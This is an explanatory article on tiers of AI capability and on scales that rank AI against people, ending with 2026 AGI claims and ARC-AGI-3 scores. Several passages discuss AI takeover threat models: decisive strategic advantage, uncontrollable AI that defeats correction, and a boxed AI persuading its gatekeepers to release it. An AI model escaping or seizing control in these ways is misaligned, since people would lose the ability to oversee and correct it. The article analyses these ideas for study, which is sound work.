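# Tiers of AI capability: human-level, superhuman and godlike AI, and what each would need to hold real-world power

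## What human-level, superhuman and godlike AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a delivery route. Writers on the future of AI often rank systems in tiers by their cognitive ability relative to people, and three labels are common. A human-level system roughly matches a person across most thinking tasks. A superhuman system does better than people, at one task or at nearly all of them. Godlike AI is an informal name for AI so far beyond humanity that people could not resist or understand it.

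Even the lowest tier is hard to define. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles about risks from AI, counts a system as human-level if it can solve most of the cognitive problems that an average human can solve. In the expert surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) collected in *Superintelligence*, a machine counts as human-level if it could do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means something close to this, though the company OpenAI sets it higher, at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". These definitions are loose enough that people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.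 Cotra also thought that the field needed clearer milestones regardless.

"Human-level" is hard to define partly because AI systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. AISafety.info expects this to continue, and thinks AI will probably be vastly superhuman at some important things before it reaches human level at everything. There may never be a system whose abilities are all close to human level.

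"Superhuman" has the opposite problem, because it can describe a system that beats people only at chess. Bostrom therefore used a separate term, superintelligence, for a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify because it is smart only at chess. The combined estimates of the experts Bostrom surveyed gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom thought a quick succession was more likely than they did.

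### Where the words come from

Concern about machines more intelligent than people is older than the terms used to describe them here. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, but wrote that we might still keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Turing was treating how well a machine thinks as a separate matter from who controls it. Elsewhere that year, he was less confident that people would keep control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes a passage in which thinking machines soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and people should expect them "to take control".

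The oldest term still in use comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an intelligence explosion. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Good concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often omit.

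Good's definition covers only thinking. It compares the machine with one clever person at a time and does not mention armies, factories or money. Good treated control of such machines as a separate, political matter. Good (1962) had already suggested that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so it is not mainly a warning. Good also guessed that people would probably build this "deus ex machina" in their own image.

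In his 2014 book, the best known on the subject, Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to describe how well a system thinks. The term extends Good's idea by comparing the system with humans in general rather than with one clever man. Bostrom uses a second term, "decisive strategic advantage", for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let the system dominate the world completely.

The most recent label, "God-like AI", partly undid that separation. Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups who had grown frightened of the industry's direction, used it in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). He thought a three-letter acronym failed to convey the enormity of AGI, so he called it God-like AI instead. Using the term for a tier above superintelligence therefore stretches its original meaning. Hogarth did not use it strictly either, since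 he later wrote that much of the debate depended on whether AGI, once it arrives, "is God-like or merely 'human level'".

Hogarth defines God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and "can transform the world around it". He says it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". Good and Bostrom defined their machines by intellectual ability alone, but Hogarth's definition also includes an effect on the world, as does the informal sense of godlike AI as something nobody could resist. Accepting the label therefore means partly accepting that enough intelligence brings irresistible power, which is a main point of dispute in the field.

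### Intelligence, capability and power

Intelligence, capability and power are distinct. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, capability is what a system can do with the tools and access it has, and power is what it can make happen when somebody resists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known technical definition of intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition shows how easily the three are confused, since achieving a goal in the world may depend as much on equipment and opponents as on thought.

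Suppose a machine is sealed in a room with no network connection, robots or bank account. People pass questions in and get written answers back. The machine can settle open problems in mathematics and design a vaccine in an afternoon, and by any test of reasoning it is far above every living person. Yet nothing outside the room changes until somebody reads an answer and acts on it. The staff can ignore the answers or, as Turing proposed, turn off the power. The machine still has some influence, because its answers affect the people who read them. Bostrom says a machine with great social skill could talk its gatekeepers into letting it out, but whether that works also depends on the gatekeepers.

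An ordinary control program that ran a country's power grid would have almost no intelligence but enormous capability. It would be unable to hold a conversation, and a bright child would beat it at most puzzles. But it would match supply to demand from second to second and open and close breakers at thousands of substations, and one bad setting could black out every city in the country. How much power it had would depend mostly on circumstances outside the program. If engineers could switch to manual control in ten minutes, it could do great damage but could not stop them from taking over. If the last people who knew how to run the grid by hand had retired, the same program would be much harder to remove. Connecting the machine in the sealed room to the grid's controls would greatly increase its capability without changing its intelligence.

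Something like the second case happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Bostrom recounts. A large seller in the American markets used a program to sell a great many stock-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them among themselves, which pushed up the volume. The selling program was built to treat high volume as a sign that buyers were plentiful, so it sold faster, and prices fell further. At the lowest point, the market had lost a trillion dollars in value. Then an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. Bostrom remarks that none of these programs was particularly intelligent. They did their damage through their speed and their access to the market.

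A high test score can also overstate an AI's general ability. Bostrom writes that if we learned some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose tricks for intelligence tests, with less general intelligence than a normal adult. He prefers to ask whether a system excels at specific strategically important tasks, and lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work.

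Some researchers would drop the word "intelligence" from discussions of AI risk. Victoria Krakovna argues in *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* that the word makes people think of consciousness or human-like feeling, or of mathematics when they should be thinking of politics and manipulation. One commenter replied that a robotic arm's strength is also a capability, so the word "capabilities" doesn't single out the thinking that produces so many skills together. That objection seems fair, and it is a reason to keep both words.

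Power needs its own term because it is relative to whoever opposes the system. In Bostrom's account, an agent's ability to shape the future depends on its own faculties and resources and on how they compare with those of other agents with different goals. Several writers have coined terms specifically for power. Andrew Critch and David Krueger use "prepotent AI" for AI with transformative effects that humanity could not stop, and they distinguish it from both generally intelligent and superintelligent AI. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) commends the term. AISafety.info describes "uncontrollable AI" as AI that can defeat any measure people take to correct or restrict it. Such a system need not be an AGI. Very strong hacking skills might be enough if they made it practically impossible to shut down.

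### Why different outcomes have different bars

A tier describes how well a system thinks. A bar is the full set of conditions an outcome requires, including the system's ability, the number of copies running, access to tools and machinery, and the strength of the opposition. Regulators have faced the same distinction when trying to decide when an AI system should trigger special rules. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, found that not all thresholds should be properties of the model itself.

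*When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against using "human-level" as the warning sign. It treats human level as a stand-in for the thresholds that matter, one that gets worse as AI approaches them. AI almost never needs to match people at everything to reach those thresholds. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players probably had poorer intuition than their opponents, and won because they could search through so many more moves. Go programs that could defeat the best humans had a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew of it. A missing human skill is therefore reassuring only if the outcome in question needs that skill. Human level may also not be enough. A research system that was truly only human-level would speed up science no more than one extra colleague would, so any leap would have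 to come from something else, such as being easy to copy or having broader knowledge.

One reader replied that people need a shorthand and that this one is familiar. A stronger objection is that the thresholds may not lie far apart. Krakovna expects planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception to improve together as models grow. If they do, "human-level" may be a tolerable warning sign. But this argument applies only to skills. Greater size does not give a model more access or reduce the opposition it faces, and both vary greatly from one outcome to the next.

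Doing a job perhaps requires the least of an AI system. It needs the skills of that job, the accounts and tools a worker would have, and a running cost below the wage, but it does not have to overcome anybody. Still, a program that could do most remote jobs is a standard example of AI that might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Speeding up AI research is a narrower outcome, and people have defined its threshold more exactly. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration as AI being as useful to a company as making its employees work five times faster, given a computing budget for AI assistance equal to total salaries. Research as a whole would not necessarily go five times faster, since labour is only one of its inputs. AI can matter before it replaces researchers. Whatever still needs a human becomes the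 bottleneck, and the AI's effect depends on how long that bottleneck lasts.

To cause a disaster, a system needs access to something dangerous and defences that fail, possibly only once. It doesn't have to be intelligent, as the trading programs of 2010 showed on a modest scale, and it doesn't have to survive. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process would have caused a catastrophe without dominating anything.

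Taking control requires more, because the control has to last. A takeover means AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without killing people. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* uses a similar phrase, "taking control over the future from humans". In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and argues that systems with only human-level skills might manage it if there were enough of them.

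A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which one side could dominate the world against all opposition, whether or not it chooses to. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what gives a side this advantage depends on the era, since a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from present and future attacks.

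Bostrom uses a simple calculation to show how much can depend on the gap between rivals. Suppose that every AI project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence twelve months after it starts from human level. Its rival's AI won't be doing most of the work of improving itself until month fifteen. A six-month lead is not unusual. In the six twentieth-century technology races that Bostrom tabulated, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellites, the runner-up trailed by between one and sixty months.

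History offers no clear example of a decisive military advantage. Bostrom thought that the United States may have had one, or been in a position to get one, while it alone had nuclear weapons. One participant in Katja Grace's reading group on his book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) doubted this. The Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have broken it. The group also argued over the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, since disease and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to their victories. Both arguments were about how much the other side could endure and who would join in, as well as how good the weapons were.

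Killing everyone is a different task from holding power. The AI would not need to govern anything afterwards, but it would have to leave no survivors, even in remote places. Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, described in Scientific American in 2025 a project that started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed across the planet". An AI that failed to kill everyone for those reasons could still control every capital city.

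AISafety.info considers superintelligence by far the highest of the usual milestones, but says it might come only a short time after the others. It is much less clear whether real-world outcomes would follow one another as closely. A system that can do a job or speed up research still lacks some of what it would need to take control. We don't know how hard each missing requirement would be to meet, or whether what the system already has would quickly let it get the rest.

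## Scales that rank AI against people

Several researchers have tried to replace loose labels such as "human-level" with defined levels. They have to choose which people to compare the AI with, which tasks to compare them on, and which tools each side may use. Their choices differ, so the same system can count as human-level on one scale and fall short on another.

### Comparing AI with individuals

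The philosopher David Chalmers defined three levels in *The Singularity* (2010). AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers defined these levels to set out Good's argument for an intelligence explosion step by step. In his version, people will build AI, AI will soon (within decades) lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single quantity by which any two systems could be compared, which Chalmers acknowledged some people would deny. The mouse comparison shows the difficulty, because nobody knows how to measure the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a genius and then check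 whether a machine exceeds the genius by as much.

Chalmers judged intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine's rank does not depend on whether it is conscious. He also separated intelligence from speed, so a machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a thousand times faster, would rank no higher on his scale, although it would get far more done.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance and generality separately instead of using a single measure. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do at a given level of performance. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms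 everyone.

Generality has only two values, narrow and general. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is an Exceptional narrow AI. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, is a Superhuman narrow AI because it does this better than the world's top scientists. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system that outperformed everyone across such a range would be an artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

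Each level sets a minimum performance on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could perform far above that level on some of them. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high. They matched several older definitions of AGI to the Competent level, but OpenAI's stricter definition fits better two levels up, at Exceptional.

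These levels are harder to reach than they sound because they compare AI only with "skilled" adults. To rate a system's English writing, for example, a tester would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in twenty can program, the median programmer is better at programming than 97.5% of all adults. No person reaches the median of skilled adults in most fields at once, since that would mean being at least an average lawyer, radiologist, programmer and translator of Japanese, among much else. A Competent AGI would therefore have a broader range of skills than any human who has ever lived, though it would be only average at each of them.

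*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality, the other half of the scale, as a yes-or-no property. They proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The objection seems right, because a system that could do half of all office work and none of the rest would be neither narrow nor general in any useful sense.

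Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate axis with six levels, which are no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to allow. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone learning to drive may need a car that doesn't. The machine in the sealed room from the previous section could be Superhuman in performance while people used it only as a consultant.

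The performance levels rate what a system could do, even if users get less out of it. By that standard, the image generator DALL-E 2 was an Expert system, because it produced better pictures than most people can draw. In practice, it may have been only Competent, since most users found it hard to write prompts that produced its best images.

### Comparing AI with people in one domain

Arbital, a reference site with many articles on AI alignment, has a longer ladder. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* compares an AI with its operators or rivals in one domain at a time, and illustrates most of the levels with computer chess:

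- **Strictly infrahuman:** the AI can do nothing that its operators can't, like a chess program in 1966 against a master.
- **Infrahuman:** it is clearly weaker but sometimes makes a surprising move, as in 1986.
- **Par-human:** it wins some and loses some, like a home computer in 1991 against a strong amateur.
- **High-human:** it performs as well as exceptionally good people, as just before 1996.
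- **Superhuman:** it always wins, as in 2006.
- **Efficient:** human advice no longer improves its play, as in about 2016.
- **Strongly superhuman:** it is better by orders of magnitude, or wins in ways that leave experts shocked.
- **Optimal:** no better play is possible, as in computer checkers from 2007.

The level depends on the opponent. The home computer of 1991 was par-human only because the person across the board was an amateur.

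A chess program is "efficient" once a human partner adds nothing to its play. For years, a person and a program playing as a team, known as centaur chess, could beat a program playing alone. Arbital gives an uncertain date for when this changed, with a note requesting a citation.

A second article, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, gives a more exact definition. An agent is efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. A large company's share price is an example. It is often wrong, and it may drop sharply next month, but if you think you can reliably foresee 10% monthly moves in the biggest American companies, you are almost certainly mistaken. Similarly, a superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you would have no way of knowing that its estimate was 10% too high. If you had a method for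 finding out, it could use the same method to correct itself.

The same idea applies to choosing actions. An ordinary player who sees a modern chess program make a strange move should conclude that the move is better than it looks. When the article was written, a grandmaster with hours to think could still sometimes find a real mistake in such a program's play. An agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent.

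An AI can be superhuman without being efficient, as the Go programs with a blind spot show. It can also be optimal without being superhuman, as in noughts and crosses, which people can learn to play perfectly. How far an AI can surpass people therefore depends partly on how far the best human performance in a domain is from optimal. In Go, that gap turned out to be larger than the masters had thought. Some had believed they were one or two stones weaker than God, but after playing the program AlphaGo they put the difference at three or four.

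Efficiency also does not guarantee success, since it only means making the best of the available options. A perfect chess program left with a lone king against a king and queen will lose to any competent player, even though nobody could suggest better moves.

### Comparing AI with organisations

In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard for superintelligence (ASI). The paper defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to beat large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. One example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than this group in a tenth of the time or less.

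With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years of work, which the ASI would have to outdo within a year. The team was thinking of a group the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. They allow the ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. They also recognise an intermediate system that matches experts across a broad range of tasks but doesn't surpass them. Such a system would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, but they don't name it.

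Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent AGI of Morris and colleagues, but the two definitions don't quite match. Genewein and colleagues use the median performance of today's humans as their standard, while a Competent AGI has to match the median among people who have the relevant skill. For programming, the first standard is lower because the median person can't program at all.

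The theoretical endpoint of the same scale is universal AI, which ranks above ASI. The concept comes from a mathematical measure of intelligence that does not refer to people.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. The best strategy with fair coins is always to guess one, but if the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

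An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Σ means that we add up the expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

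Suppose the only environments are a coin game, a maze and chess, and their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 6 bits long, though real ones would be much longer. The weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. A chess specialist earns the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere, so its score is 1/64, or about 0.016. A generalist earns 0.8 in the coin game, 0.6 in the maze and 0.1 at chess, so its score is 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64, or about 0.277. The generalist scores almost eighteen times higher, even though it is much worse at chess. Legg and Hutter gave Deep Blue a very low rank for the same reason.

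Nobody can compute the score exactly. To find K(μ), you would need to know that no program shorter than the one you have describes the environment. You could try running every shorter program, but some of them would never stop, and no general method can tell you in advance which ones. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. A tester could still estimate the score by generating random programs and testing the agent in the environments they describe. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a test of this kind.

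A deeper problem is that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice. A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose we switch to a machine with the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit, the coin game 5 and the maze 6. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist about 0.084, so their order has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

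*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, with the right reference machine, a single chosen environment can determine any agent's score almost entirely. Under the original measure, a theoretical agent named AIXI has the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score as close as desired to the minimum, and the score of any computable agent as close as desired to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective unless somebody can identify a natural machine to use.

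Legg and Hutter had already conceded in *Universal Intelligence* that rankings can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines, but they had no elegant way to choose a particular one.

Others object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor (the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence) as the justification for the weights.

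The formula is also hard to use for ranking AI against people because nobody knows where people fall on it. *Universal Intelligence* suggests that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the score to argue that intelligence is a continuum extending well beyond human level, with AIXI, their universal AI, at the end, rather than using it literally. AIXI is not computable either, so people could only build approximations to it. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of human interest. That would bring it closer to what people care about, but somebody would have to choose the tasks.

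### Which people, and with which tools?

The other scales compare AI with people, but they differ in which people they use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side may use. He examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills or on its profile across human mental abilities.

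In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind team (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposes testing AI against a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They would rank a system separately on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Scoring above the median on all ten is a lower standard than matching the median professional in each profession, because most people in the sample would have no training in any given profession.

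The table sets these definitions side by side.

| Scale | Comparison group | Human-level | Above human level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Individual people | AI: at least an average human | AI+: above the most intelligent human | AI++: as far above that person as that person is above a mouse |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults, task by task | Competent: at least the 50th percentile | Superhuman: above everyone | ASI: above everyone on a wide range of tasks |
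| Arbital | Operators or rivals in one domain | Par-human: wins some, loses some | Superhuman: always wins | Optimal: no better performance is possible |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | Above the median on all ten faculties | No separate level | 99th percentile on all ten faculties |
| Genewein and colleagues | The median person, then large groups of experts | AGI: the median person on most cognitive tasks | ASI: beats tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time | Universal AI: a theoretical limit |
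| Legg-Hutter measure | No people; all computable environments | No level defined | No level defined | AIXI |

Even after researchers agree on whom to test, people's performance depends on their tools. An engineer with a computer can do things that an equally clever engineer with a slide rule could not. Genewein and colleagues argue that if people may use any technology they can invent, no AI could ever outrank them, because they could build an ASI and have it do the task. They therefore limit the experts to 2010 technology and ten years of work, limits they think would prevent the experts from building an ASI first.

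Fixing the date makes the definition stable but less informative about power. Anyone who opposes an AI in 2030 will have the tools of 2030, perhaps including other AI systems. An AI could beat 20,000 experts equipped as they were in 2010 and still lose to a smaller group with modern equipment.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that avoids choosing a date. A system would be an ASI if it did just as well alone as with a large group of people. This resembles Arbital's "efficient", since human help would add nothing. They decided against it partly because it might set the level much higher, if people can keep contributing to AI's work far into the superhuman range. They also thought it would encourage a mistake, because somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile, even if people could add no useful thinking.

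Tools complicate the AI's side of the comparison as well. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to take each test with the same access to tools. They also want to score the whole AI system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit the odd result that a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody attaches better software to it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the right comparison may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, we should probably compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

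### Why an organisation is harder to outrank than a person

The scales also differ on whether superintelligence means outperforming every individual or outperforming organisations. Outperforming every individual is the lower standard, because a system could do that and still lose to a group. Genewein and colleagues count a group's performance as the best it could achieve, whether through its cleverest member or a team of the ideal size, so a system that beats the group must also beat every member.

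Suppose 20,000 equally good engineers need five years, or 100,000 person-years, to design an airliner. An AI that did every part of the job five times as fast as any of them would outrank each engineer, but working alone it would need 20,000 years. Running many copies could bring that much closer to five years. However, a ranking against individuals doesn't measure how many copies exist or whether they can work together.

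The difference is smaller for work that people can't easily divide. A thousand mathematicians may find a particular proof no sooner than the best of them would have alone, so beating all of them may be only slightly harder than beating the best one.

Some people go further and describe corporations as superintelligences that already exist. Arbital rejects this because companies make mistakes that outsiders can see, and so are not efficient. For example, a company's share price often rises just after it fires its chief executive, when many investors had known for years that the appointment was a mistake. One commenter on the article replied that this matters less than it seems, because being smarter than people in every way is enough to produce many of the worrying effects, but almost none of them require it.

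The commenter's point is persuasive. A company can build aircraft that no outsider could build and still make errors that outsiders can easily spot. Likewise, an AI could get more done than any organisation and still make some mistakes that people could predict, which its opponents might be able to exploit.

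## Measuring which level an AI system has reached

In September 2026, two executives announced that AI had reached the human-level tier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". According to TechSpot (2026), it was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

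Neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Huang also sells the chips that AI runs on. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from the verdict, though that doesn't make it false. Brockman was fairly open about the vagueness. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled expecting a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

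A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests and definitions that researchers had proposed, and concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests have little in common. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The coffee test, suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, so the machine needs a body. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The comparison also included the levels of Morris and colleagues. Nobody had tried Astra on some of these, and the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

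People can also easily credit one system with another's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. OpenAI said that an unreleased model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when the AGI Society wrote about it. The AGI Society observed that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together.

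Even people who agree on what the models can do disagree about the label. Musser interviewed three of them for Scientific American in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, who helped to found the field, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, another founder, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. More test results would not settle the disagreement, because the three apply different standards.

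### A worked example: ARC-AGI-3

Even a single test can produce very different results for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games, which the ARC Prize Foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would be of little help.

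The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore scores a player on how many moves each level takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of moves the AI made, and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. If the median person needed 10 moves, an AI that needed 20 would score (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needed 100 would score 1%. A cap slightly above 100% stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An AI that played the first three levels as efficiently as the median person and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, for the game. The final score is the average over all the games.

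When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, still surprisingly low for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what it can remember. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much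 text.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% on non-public games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The first score used the maximum reasoning setting and the second used "high". At the maximum setting, Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter, so nearly all of the gap came from the harness. Across reasoning settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter.

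The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the higher score as the less genuine one, which seems too harsh. The adapter contained no hints about the games and only let Astra keep its own reasoning between moves, as it can in ordinary use. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too. Other harnesses supply part of the answer. The Foundation cites one that researchers built with knowledge of a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize now publishes both of Astra's scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with it. The adapter score better reflects what a customer would get.

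Whether Astra's score counts as human-level also depends on which humans it is compared with. About 500 members of the public took part in the original tests, with ten people trying each game. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten could finish it, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to complete it, so a score of 100% is well above the average person's. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. By that estimate, Astra scored higher than the average tester would have, even with the standard harness, but it was still well below the official baseline.

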